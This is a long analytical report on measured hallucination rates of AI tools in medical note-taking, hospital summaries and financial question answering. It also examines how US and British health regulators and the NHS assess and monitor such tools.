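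Nine vendors' systems fabricated information. Some added steps to the treatment plan that nobody in the recording had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy or a blood test. Others recorded "no masses found" or described the patient as anxious, although neither subject had come up. Twelve systems named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two tests, and six missed them in both.

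The audit counted hallucinations in nine of the 20 systems, but it lists wrong drugs separately. A wrong drug contradicts the recording, so it is a hallucination by the definition used here, which brings the count to at least 12.

These are shares of vendors, each of which submitted two notes. If every note had the same independent chance of containing a fabrication, nine failures among 20 vendors would correspond to about 26% of notes. That estimate is very rough because all the vendors worked from the same two recordings. A single drug name that was hard to hear could account for all twelve drug errors. The test is good evidence of how many products can fail on an ordinary-sounding task, but it provides very little information about how often any one of them fails in a year of consultations.

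It may also have been too easy on the vendors. They produced the notes offline and unobserved, then signed a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario points out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times. On the other hand, the arrangement began in April 2025, so the notes are well over a year old and some of the products will have changed.

Inaccurate notes did little to reduce a vendor's chances of approval. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. Vendors needed 371 points to win approval but had no minimum score on any criterion, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still be approved. Approved vendors scored an average of 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores in future AI procurements, but it rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security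 and bias more weight.

### Summaries of hospital records

Summarising a hospital record means selecting from notes that many people wrote at different times. The newest large measurement suggests that this is harder than a scribe's task of writing up one conversation. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues tested Epic IP Insights, a summariser built into Epic's record system, in a network of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises their August 2026 preprint.

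The researchers collected 706 summaries and split each into small factual statements, which they call atomic content units. They built an automated detector to judge whether each statement was a hallucination, developed it on 30 summaries, and compared its judgements with physicians' on five more. In the remaining 671 summaries, the detector flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 statements, or about seven of the 60 in an average summary.

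The detector agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of 295 statements and disagreed on nine. That 3% disagreement is large relative to a hallucination rate of 12%. If the same pattern held throughout, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if all nine disagreements were false alarms, to about 15%, if all nine were hallucinations the detector missed. The detector was also checked on only five summaries before it judged 671.

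Yesil Science overstates the findings when it describes the flagged statements as fabricated and accuses the tool of cherry-picking. A flagged statement may be a contradiction or a small distortion. The cherry-picking accusation is based on the tool using, on average, only 5.8% of the available notes, but hospital notes repeat one another a great deal, so a summary can skip most of them without losing much. The low percentage is a good reason to look for omissions, but it doesn't show how many there were.

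The tool was also inconsistent. The researchers compared 385 summaries with the replacements the tool generated for them, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Two doctors who open the same patient's record may therefore read different accounts, and checking one summary does not verify its replacement.

Stanford Medicine had milder findings when it piloted its own tool for drafting discharge summaries, which tell a patient's other doctors what happened in hospital. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), the pilot covered 384 discharges, and physicians used the AI's text in their final note 57% of the time. Physicians gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries, reporting missing information in 25%, factual mistakes in 20% and made-up content in 2%.

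Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) calls the summaries safe and the errors rare. "Rare" describes the made-up content better than the factual mistakes, many of which would count as hallucinations in this report because they contradict the record. The feedback also came from doctors at work, who can report only the errors they notice. Their impressions of how much time the tool saved were unreliable. TechTarget reports that more than 65% of the clinicians thought it saved them time, and nearly a third estimated over 15 minutes per summary, but the measured average was 2.9 minutes and not statistically significant.

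### When the input is already wrong

The studies above measured whether models stuck to a source assumed to be correct. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, instead planted false information in the input. Their first experiment put invented medical terms into prompts for six models. Medical Economics (2025) reports that the models hallucinated in 50% to 82.7% of cases, typically by explaining the invented term as if it were real. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, hallucinated in 53% of cases. A one-line warning that the input might contain inaccuracies reduced GPT-4o's rate to 23%.

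A later Mount Sinai study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, examined false medical claims and their wording. Eyal Klang, who heads generative AI at Mount Sinai, told HIT Consultant (2026) that current systems can treat confident medical language as true by default, even when it is clearly wrong. They are therefore particularly likely to accept a false claim written like a professional discharge summary.

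These rates apply only when the input contains something false. If one record in 200 contained a false term like those the researchers planted, a model that accepted such terms 53% of the time would repeat the error in about 0.27% of all records. The overall rate depends as much on how often real records contain such errors, which the experiments don't measure.

One system's mistake could spread to another. HIT Consultant describes how an AI summariser could amplify a human error or an earlier AI hallucination already in a patient's record. A study that compares the summary with its source would not count a faithfully copied false diagnosis as a hallucination. A hospital could therefore measure a low hallucination rate at every step and still accumulate false entries, because each tool relies on the previous tool's output.

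### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table puts the main results side by side.

| Source | Task | Share of what | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Notes from mock consultations | Sentences | 1.47% |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Notes from two simulated recordings | Vendors | 45% fabricated information, 60% named a wrong drug |
| Yesil Science, on Bodanki and colleagues | Summaries of hospital records | Small factual statements | 11.79% |
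| epocrates, on the Stanford pilot | Discharge summaries in daily use | Summaries | 2% had made-up content, 20% factual mistakes |
| Medical Economics, on Mount Sinai | Prompts with an invented term | Test cases | 50% to 82.7% |

Converting the results to hallucinations per document makes them only partly comparable. The consultation notes had about 0.42 per document and the Epic summaries about seven, some 17 times as many, but this ratio doesn't measure how much worse Epic's tool is than GPT-4 was in 2023. Epic's tool had to summarise real hospital records, while GPT-4 worked from the transcript of a single staged appointment. Reviewers of the consultation notes also counted bad sentences, so a sentence with two wrong statements counted only once. Doctors judged the notes, while software judged the summaries.

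Definitions also vary. The Ontario evaluators counted wrong drugs separately from invented content, and the Stanford physicians did the same with factual mistakes, whereas Asgari and colleagues count contradictions and inventions together. The Stanford rate is 2% if only invented content counts and over 20% if factual mistakes are included.

A recent review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, gathered 21 sources but did not combine their results because the study designs, models, settings, outcome measures and definitions of hallucination differed too much. Only five of the 21 were empirical studies or evaluations of models. The rest were reviews, conceptual papers and expert opinion, so there is much less evidence on medical hallucination than the size of the literature suggests.

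Comparisons of hallucination rates are reliable only within a single study, where the task and the method of counting hallucinations stay the same, such as when a study tests different prompts on the same model.

### From the draft to the patient

Nearly all these figures describe drafts that no clinician has corrected yet. Stephen Crawford, the Ontario minister responsible for the procurement, responded to the audit by saying that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). The audit found guidelines telling doctors to review the notes, but no requirement to confirm in the software that they had done so. Supply Ontario has said it will work with vendors on whether future systems can include such a confirmation. Ticking a box wouldn't prove that a doctor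 had read the note, but it would interrupt one who was about to file it unread.

Review often appears to be light. In the seven-hospital study, 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed felt comfortable relying on the summaries with little verification. That share looks alarmingly high if the detector is even roughly right, because each summary would then have contained several unsupported statements. Yesil Science instead presents the figure as a sign of distrust, since fewer than half were comfortable.

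Doctors may also edit AI drafts less than the drafts need. *Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025) examined summaries by a model built into the record system. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that, in a pilot on 100 admissions, residents (doctors in training) changed a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of physicians' summaries. But the senior doctors who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, would produce this pattern, although a smooth draft could also need fewer changes of style.

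Once a false entry is in the record, other people and systems may act on it without seeing where it came from. A man in London received an invitation to diabetic eye screening after an AI summary included an invented diagnosis of diabetes. Someone who knows he isn't diabetic can question such a letter, but patients are much less able to spot a false test result or a medicine they supposedly took years ago.

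Usually no clinician checks a consumer chatbot's answer before it reaches the patient. The person asking has to judge the answer, often without the knowledge to do so, and may have introduced a false premise by misremembering the name of a drug or condition. The Mount Sinai experiment with invented terms tested how models respond to that kind of mistake. But it used models that are now more than a year old and prompts written by researchers, so we can't infer from its rates how often real users receive a false answer or act on one. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, included chatbots in its list of health technology hazards for 2026. The list is based on expert judgement about where harm is likely, not on a count of cases.

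### How much harm has anyone shown?

Very little is known about how often hallucinations harm patients, mainly because few studies have looked. Asgari and colleagues used staged consultations, and the Ontario recordings were also staged, so neither involved real patients who could be harmed. The seven-hospital figures come from real records, but they count statements rather than injuries.

At the pooled rate for consultation notes, 1,000 notes would contain about 187 major hallucinations. If doctors caught 90% of them, an illustrative figure, about 19 would remain in the records. These studies do not estimate how many of those 19 would harm a patient.

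The Stanford pilot comes closest to measuring what reaches patients, because physicians used the drafts for real discharges and rated their safety. But 100 rated summaries are too few to rule out uncommon injuries. Even if all 100 had been harmless, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful summaries would be 3%, or 30 in every 1,000 discharges.

A lack of reported injuries would also be weak evidence that AI errors are harmless. An injury appears in the statistics as an AI error only if someone notices that an entry in the patient's record is false, connects it to what happened to the patient, and finds out that software wrote it. Studies could avoid this problem by marking which entries began as AI drafts, checking a random sample against recordings, and following the patients whose notes contained errors. For comparison, they would need to do the same for notes that doctors wrote themselves.

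## What proof of reliability do health regulators ask for?

Health regulators in the United States and Britain consider what a product is for before they ask how reliable it is. If a manufacturer intends its software to diagnose or treat patients, the software is a medical device and the manufacturer needs evidence that it is safe. If the same model only writes up consultations, the manufacturer usually doesn't have to give the regulator any evidence, however often the notes contain hallucinations.

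### Intended use decides what counts as a device

FDA regulates products rather than models. Its *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that developers don't generally intend large general-purpose models as medical devices. But a company that builds one into a diagnostic tool may have made a device. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also decides whether a product is a device by the purpose the manufacturer states in the instructions, labels and advertising.

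| Product | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads a scan and suggests a diagnosis | Device | Device |
| Scribe that only transcribes and summarises | Probably not a device | Usually not a device, if a clinician reviews the output |
| Scribe that also suggests diagnoses or treatments | Possibly a device | Device |
| Decision support for clinicians | Depends on a four-part test | Depends on the stated purpose |
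| General chatbot | Outside FDA's current oversight | Depends on the stated purpose |

The US and UK treat AI scribes similarly. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a US think tank, expects software that only transcribes clinical notes to fall outside FDA's oversight, but says FDA could regulate the same software if it generated diagnostic or treatment suggestions. The MHRA made a similar distinction in guidance published on 29 July 2026. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to health service managers that the MHRA's chief executive also signed, says scribes become medical devices when their makers intend them to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions.

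The four-part test for decision support comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law. Software is exempt from device regulation if it does not analyse medical images or signals, works with ordinary medical information, advises a health professional rather than a patient, and lets that professional independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA updated its guidance on such software in January 2026, but guidance only interprets the test and cannot change it.

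The last condition is hard to apply to a language model, because the model can generate false reasons as well as false advice. When it recommends a drug and cites a plausible study, the doctor seems to have a basis to review. But the study may not exist, so the condition protects patients only if the doctor opens the source.

Developers also have less official advice on what evidence to collect. According to the blog Awesome Capital (2026), FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on the day it announced the January changes.

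A chatbot's actual use can differ greatly from its intended use. MedTech Dive reports that FDA doesn't regulate commercial chatbots, although nearly a quarter of language model users in one study said they had used a model for mental health. A chatbot's developer still has to give FDA less evidence than the maker of a narrow tool for doctors.

### ISO 14971 and the manufacturer's own limits

Device makers generally manage risk under ISO 14971, an international standard. The manufacturer lists the ways its device could cause harm, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and compares the results with limits it set in advance. It then reduces the risks that exceed those limits, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and updates the analysis as reports come in from users. The probability of harm roughly corresponds to h × (1 − d) × s in the earlier formula.

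ISO 14971 ranks safer design above added safeguards, and safeguards above warnings. For a chatbot that might invent an insulin dose, the best solution is to stop the language model from setting doses. The next best is a cap on how far a dose can change, and the weakest is a notice telling the patient to check with a doctor. The standard doesn't set an acceptable probability for any harm, so two manufacturers could follow it correctly and accept different hallucination rates.

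### Has FDA cleared a generative device?

In September 2026, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, cites UpDoc, an insulin app, as a language model product that FDA had already cleared. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc's maker describes the app as the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing language models.

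FDA's record supports part of each claim. FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 as a drug dose calculator for adults with type 2 diabetes (FDA, 2025, K253281). A healthcare provider sets the treatment plan, including the starting and maximum doses and the rules for adjusting the dose. Patients report their blood glucose, meals and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking, and the software calculates the next dose solely from the provider's plan.

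The clearance letter, its summary and FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describe a "Conversation Service", which talks to the patient, and a separate "Clinical Service", but none of them mentions a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* reports the same division in a patent, where a language model conducts the conversation and extracts the values, and a clinical algorithm calculates the dose.

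FDA has therefore cleared a product that contains a language model, if its maker's description is right, but it has not cleared a language model to make treatment decisions. The spokesperson's answer may rest on FDA's definition of a "GenAI-enabled device", a term its 2024 paper reserved for devices in which generative methods are integral to the output or functionality. A product with a chat feature that patients can bypass by typing in their readings might not meet that definition.

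A hallucination could still affect the dose. If a patient says their glucose is 118 and the conversation service records 181, the calculator will apply the doctor's rules correctly to the wrong number. By default, UpDoc limits each dose adjustment to 20%. It also locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention if they report a symptom the plan doesn't cover. These safeguards limit the damage from a wrong number without depending on the language model.

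UpDoc needed no clinical trial. It used the 510(k) route, in which FDA decides whether a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case an older insulin calculator called d-Nav. The company submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests and, according to FDA's summary, performed no clinical testing. This evidence is reasonable for the calculator, since engineers can inspect its fixed rules, but it gives little information about how often the conversation service mishears or invents a reading.

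FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan, which lets the company make listed changes without a new submission. After each change, the software must pass 100% of its tests, keep its dosing logic deterministic (the same inputs always give the same dose), and import data from other sources with no mismatches. These requirements are strict, but by the rule of three, a perfect score on 300 randomly chosen readings would still allow an error rate of up to 1%. The summary does not include the number of tests.

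### FDA's grid of activity and consequence

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper on how it might regulate devices that rely on generative AI. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. FDA states that the paper proposes no policy change, communicates no expectations about evidence, and leaves open whether FDA has the legal power to do what it discusses. It contains 26 questions and sets no acceptable hallucination rate. Its proposals matter mainly as a sign of what FDA may require later.

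The paper begins with a grid, with one axis ranking what the software does. At the lowest level, the software gives information, such as a cardiovascular risk score, without directing anyone. At the next level it directs an action, such as urging a user to seek emergency care. Above that it takes actions under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts autonomously. The other axis ranks the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

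The examples that Innolitics takes from the paper show how the axes work together. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is rated low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is rated high risk, even though both are advice. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection is rated less risky than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

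FDA would judge how directive the output is in substance, so developers couldn't lower their product's ranking by adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation. Software for patients might rank higher than software for clinicians, since patients are less able to check the output. FDA would also consider how a long conversation might drift from general information to a specific instruction. It would count unnecessary referrals as harm, so a triage chatbot could not pass by sending everyone to hospital.

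*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The comparison works for severity, but the activity axis covers only part of the probability. It reflects how much chance a person has to stop an error, which is close to the catch rate, but not how often the device makes one. Two triage chatbots with hallucination rates of 0.1% and 5% would occupy the same square. FDA would have to tell them apart by testing, and the square would determine how much testing they need.

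According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA's discussion paper assigns no level of evidence to any region of the grid and does not connect the grid to the three risk classes that FDA already uses for devices. The discussion paper also doesn't address which products count as devices, so it won't help a scribe company find out whether its product is one.

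### Testing a device the way medicine tests doctors

A conventional device has a limited set of outputs, so its maker can test them one by one. For example, a2z Radiology AI makes software that detects 182 kinds of finding in CT scans. The company says it evaluated each kind against criteria set in advance before receiving European certification in November 2026. A generative device may accept any question in any wording, so no list of tests can cover every case.

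FDA proposes testing a device's competencies, much as medical exams test a new doctor's. An exam can sample the skills the job requires without covering every possible patient. The first stage is benchmarking, in which the device is run on large sets of test cases outside patient care. The paper proposes ten elements, from which FDA and developers would choose based on the device's use and risk.

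| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Late, missed or needless escalation |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Drift or manipulation into other tasks; refusing too much |
| Safety | Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | False confidence; failure to hand over to a clinician |
| Clinical skill | Knowledge and fidelity to the task | Outdated guidelines, missed drug interactions |
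| Clinical skill | Gathering and analysing information | Missing questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical skill | Measurement and calculation | Wrong doses, units or implausible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Confusing or coercive language, automation bias |
| Generalisability | Robustness and reproducibility | Different answers to repeated or reworded questions |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Worse results for some accents, ages or literacy levels |
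| Autonomous work | Planning and use of tools | Irreversible steps without a human check |

Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists credible-looking hallucinations among the risks that prompted the discussion paper. None of the ten elements is called hallucination, but several would detect it. An invented drug interaction is a failure of knowledge, and a summary whose meaning changes when the software regenerates it is a failure of reproducibility. Many summaries changed in this way in the seven-hospital study of Epic's tool.

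Calibration and deferral matter most for hallucination because they determine whether a device can identify its doubtful answers and pass them to a person. If a device is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Suppose a well-calibrated device answers 900 questions with 99% confidence and 100 with 60% confidence. It will get about 9 of the first group and 40 of the second wrong, an error rate of 4.9%. If the device passes the 100 doubtful questions to a clinician, it will make about 9 errors in its remaining 900 answers, a rate of 1%.

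If the device is overconfident and only 95% of the first group are right, the same rule leaves 45 errors, or 5%. Deferral misses these errors because they are among the answers the device was confident about. The proposed benchmark would therefore treat false confidence on contested or outdated information as a safety failure.

A benchmark built on FDA's elements would penalize both false confidence and excessive refusal, so it could correct the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in ordinary tests. But someone still has to decide how many needless referrals to accept to avoid one false reassurance. The paper doesn't specify this number, which should differ between a rash and a stroke.

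The FDA would test the finished product, configured as patients or clinicians will use it, rather than the underlying model alone. This is better than relying on general hallucination scores.

Public test questions may have ended up in a model's training data, may have become too easy, or may not resemble real patients. According to FDA's summary of an advisory meeting, FDA scientist Dr Badano said that benchmarks allow large comparisons, but a device may score well on them by fitting one dataset. Expert reviewers adapt better, he said, but are expensive and subjective.

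A second language model could do the marking, provided it is independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. Innolitics favours this approach, in which people might mark 1,000 reports and use them to prepare a model that marks the other 9,000. But the marking model's errors limit what its results can prove. If a device hallucinates in 1% of statements and the marking model wrongly flags 3% of correct ones, the measured rate will be about 4%, even if the marking model misses no hallucinations. Developers would need to correct for this with a sample that experts have checked.

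### Five ways to confirm the results in the clinic

Benchmark results may not carry over to a busy clinic, so the second stage is clinical confirmation. The paper describes five methods, in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure.

| Method | What happens | What it can show about hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes past patients' data | Their rate on real inputs |
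| Shadow deployment | The device runs during care, but clinicians don't see its output | Their rate in the clinic's current mix of cases |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors consult the device | How they arise and develop in conversation |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the output for real cases | Which ones experts consider dangerous |
| Prospective study | The device takes part in care under a study plan | How many people catch, and what harm follows |

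The first two methods can measure the hallucination rate but not the catch rate, because nobody is relying on the output. A prospective study can measure both, though it takes longer and exposes patients to the errors. FDA says it might not always require one. Past cases may be enough for advice on poison ivy. But if a device's safety depends on doctors noticing its errors, the catch rate is the most important number, and a developer that never tests doctors with the device can only assume it.

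Open-ended questions also have no single correct answer to compare against. The FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a median clinician. The median clinician is the lower standard, since half of clinicians would do better, but it may be the fairer one if the patient's alternative is an ordinary appointment.

The paper leaves the size of these studies as an open question. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of cases contain a dangerous hallucination, a company would have to test 3,000 cases and find none. Few companies will run a study of that size unless the FDA asks for it.

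### Could monitoring in use replace some of this evidence?

The most important question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after release. Manufacturers might periodically repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics argues strongly for the trade. A study before release tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring covers the patients who actually use the device and continues through every update. The consultancy sells this kind of work, so it has a stake in the outcome, but its point about updates is sound. A manufacturer that builds on someone else's model may not control when that model changes. FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential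 information, including commitments to give notice of updates, but concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

However, monitoring finds errors only after the device has made them. Suppose a device answers 100,000 questions a month and clinicians review 300 of the answers at random. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one hallucination, they must review enough answers to include three on average. Because they see only 0.3% of answers, the device will have produced about 1,000 hallucinations by then. This takes a month at a hallucination rate of 1% and ten months at 0.1%. At a lower rate, discovery takes longer, but the device produces just as many hallucinations first unless clinicians review a larger share of its answers.

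A thousand errors might be tolerable in suggestions about poison ivy but not in insulin doses. The trade-off is therefore much easier to defend for low-risk uses, or where a safeguard such as UpDoc's dose limit contains the harm. Coleman (2026) cites a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* that found more recalls among AI devices that lacked validation. Careless companies may both skip validation and make worse products, so the study doesn't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls, but it is a reason for caution.

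Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are already too loose. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to report on their own devices. Lenz adds that the FDA may need new legal powers to carry out some of these ideas. Lenz also says the agency has been reluctant to let later data fill gaps in the original evidence, even where its guidance allows this.

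The FDA is already trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket authorisation requirements while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent that talks to patients by phone.

Comments on the discussion paper closed on 19 October 2026. Patients, healthcare providers and companies submitted hundreds of them, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). FDA plans to develop a policy, which could take years. Covington notes that FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, FDA made policy through individual decisions, approving its first change control plans as early as 2020. The first clearances of generative devices may set the standard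 of evidence in the same way.

### What the NHS asks of scribes

In England, an AI scribe that falls outside the medical device rules must still meet National Health Service (NHS) safety standards. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies two. Under DCB0129, the supplier must assess its product's clinical safety and document the result. Under DCB0160, the hospital or practice that uses the product must do the same for its own setting, with a safety case (a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe there), a log of hazards and a monitoring plan.

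Under the guidance, organisations should also have users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. Organisations should ask suppliers for evidence on errors and omissions, audit the notes regularly, and collect their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Pilots may last up to four months and are not exempt from the rules. Ontario asked less of its vendors, but the national checks in England are limited. Suppliers certify themselves for NHS England's registry, which checks that submissions are complete but does not endorse any product.

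The guidance gives 99.9% as an example of a target for system availability, but tells each organisation to define its own measures of accuracy. A hospital could write into its contract that no more than 1% of notes may contain a major hallucination, then check 300 notes after each model update. NHS England's letter recommends contracts that let buyers monitor performance and act on problems, including when the AI model changes.

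In October 2025, suppliers needed Class 1 medical device accreditation to join the planned registry, according to the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Latest news* (2026). The MHRA's July ruling removed that requirement. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* calls the ruling a departure from that policy. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, other doctors and patient advocates object that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the trade association techUK welcomed the ruling's clarity.

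The critics are right that something was lost, mainly the legal duty to monitor a product after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Device manufacturers have this duty, but a company whose scribe is not a device does not have it under the device rules. No independent test of accuracy was lost, because Class I is the lowest-risk class and manufacturers generally certify such devices themselves.

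A product can also cross the threshold without its supplier intending it. NHS England's guidance warns that users can type instructions that make a scribe suggest diagnoses or treatments. The guidance requires suppliers to build in safeguards and asks organisations to check whether new functions change a product's legal status. In its letter, NHS England expects future scribes to order medicines and tests, which would make that check more important.

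### Collecting errors after release

US device makers must report certain adverse events to FDA, which restated this duty in its clearance letter to UpDoc. In Britain, device manufacturers must report any incident that led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in health. NHS staff can report concerns about devices through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. They can also report safety problems with any product through local systems that feed a national database, the Learn from Patient Safety Events service. A false entry by an AI scribe that is not a device can therefore reach a national record, but only if staff notice and report it.

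In August 2026, the US patient-safety organisation ECRI extended its reporting network so that healthcare providers can report AI-related risks (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). This may fill part of the gap for products outside FDA's oversight.

Reports of this kind can reveal new types of failure, such as a scribe that starts confusing two drugs after an update. They can't provide a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported or how many outputs the product generated. If one scribe receives ten reports and another receives two, the first may be less accurate, or it may have more users or users who notice more errors.

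## How often do models get financial facts wrong, and what does it cost?

Language models still make many more factual errors than financial experts when they answer questions about company filings. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 7,500 questions in which 15% to 29% of GPT-5's answers contained a factual error, depending on the kind of question, compared with 1% to 3% of the experts' answers. The cost of such errors is much harder to estimate because tests like this one don't track how people use the answers.

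### A wrong figure looks like a right one

A doctor who knows the patient may notice an invented diagnosis. An analyst reading about an unfamiliar company has no reason to find revenue of $52.6 million less plausible than $48.2 million. Suppose Northmere Tools, an invented company, reports these figures in thousands of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 48,200 | 52,600 |

A model could get even this small filing wrong in several ways.

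| Error | What the model writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong period | Revenue was $52.6 million in 2025 | That is the 2024 figure |
| Wrong unit | Revenue was $48.2 billion in 2025 | The filing is in thousands, not millions |
| Another company's figure | Revenue was $61.3 million in 2025 | A competitor reported that amount |
| Faulty arithmetic | Revenue fell by 9.1% | It fell by 8.4%; the model divided by 2025 revenue instead of 2024 revenue |
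| Invented source | Note 14 blames a factory closure | The filing has no Note 14 |
| Invented rule | The law bars dividends after such a fall | No such law exists |

Most readers would question a claim that a toolmaker had revenue of $48.2 billion. The wrong period is harder to notice because 52,600 appears in the filing, so a quick search for the number would seem to confirm it.

Real models make similar mistakes. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a model gave two shares of revenue correctly, 70% and 65%, but swapped their years, so its output showed a rise instead of a fall. In another, a model attributed a different company's improved liquidity to Cadiz, whose own cash position had worsened. In a third, a model gave made-up figures for a ratio of assets to liabilities, which reversed the trend.

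Software with access to the filing can find many of these swaps. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, used a model to write nine kinds of wrong answer to 454 questions about filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A separate check confirmed that 3,654 of the answers were hallucinations. They then ran a detector, also a language model, on the answers. The table gives the detector's results for six of the nine kinds.

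| Planted error | Share the detector missed |
|---|---|
| False claim about a regulation | 5.3% |
| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Wrong name | 17.6% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Faulty reasoning | 38.2% |

In most categories, the detector was more likely to miss answers that were further from the correct one. A human reader might do the opposite, because a strange argument can raise doubts on its own, while noticing a single changed figure requires opening the filing.

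A bank should not expect these catch rates, because the researchers produced the errors on purpose and about 89% of the answers in the test were hallucinations. A detector that flagged every answer would have been right about 89% of the time, compared with 80.2% for this one. Chen and colleagues raised accuracy to 95.6% with a revised prompt, but the revised detector compares each answer with the correct one as well as with the filing, and the correct answer is not available when a model answers a new question.

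### Test scores from 2023 to 2026

FinanceBench, an early large test released in 2023, has more than 10,000 question-and-answer pairs drawn from SEC filings. GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, had mixed results that varied with how it received the relevant text, according to *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026).

Fin-RATE tests more than fact lookup. A third of its questions concern one passage of a filing, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years. Jiang and colleagues tested 17 models and a group of human experts on filings by 43 companies. The table shows two of the models, both of which received the relevant passages. GPT-5 with web search did best on questions that compare companies or follow one over time, and Fin-R1, which was trained for finance, did best on questions about a single passage.

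| | One passage | Comparing companies | Following one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully correct answers** | | | |
| Human experts | 92.4% | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 43.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| Fin-R1 | 57.5% | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| **Answers with factual errors** | | | |
| Human experts | 0.7% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 15.4% | 28.6% | 23.7% |
| Fin-R1 | 17.8% | 59.9% | 62.4% |

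The lower half of the table is closer to a hallucination rate than the upper half. Most of the remaining answers were factually sound but left out key information. On questions about one passage, GPT-5 gave such incomplete answers 41% of the time, far more often than it stated something false.

The models did much worse when they depended on a search system to find the passages. On samples of 500 questions of each kind, GPT-5's best scores were 26.2% for questions about one passage, 10.8% for comparisons and 18.8% for questions about several years. Poor search results caused most of the decline. For comparisons, even the best search method placed a relevant passage among its first ten results for fewer than 10% of questions.

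A weakness of the marking is that the three language models that judged the answers were also among the 17 tested. Jiang and colleagues weighted the judges by how well they aligned in a separate analysis, which helps, but human marking of a large sample would be more convincing. GPT-5 is also more than a year old.

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) covers newer models and resembles an analyst's job more closely. Each model has search tools, a calculator and two hours per question, and must usually combine several documents. An answer that fails on an essential fact or number scores zero, while smaller faults reduce the score. As of 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score on the 450 test questions, at 65.4%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.9% and GPT-6 Astra 53.5%.

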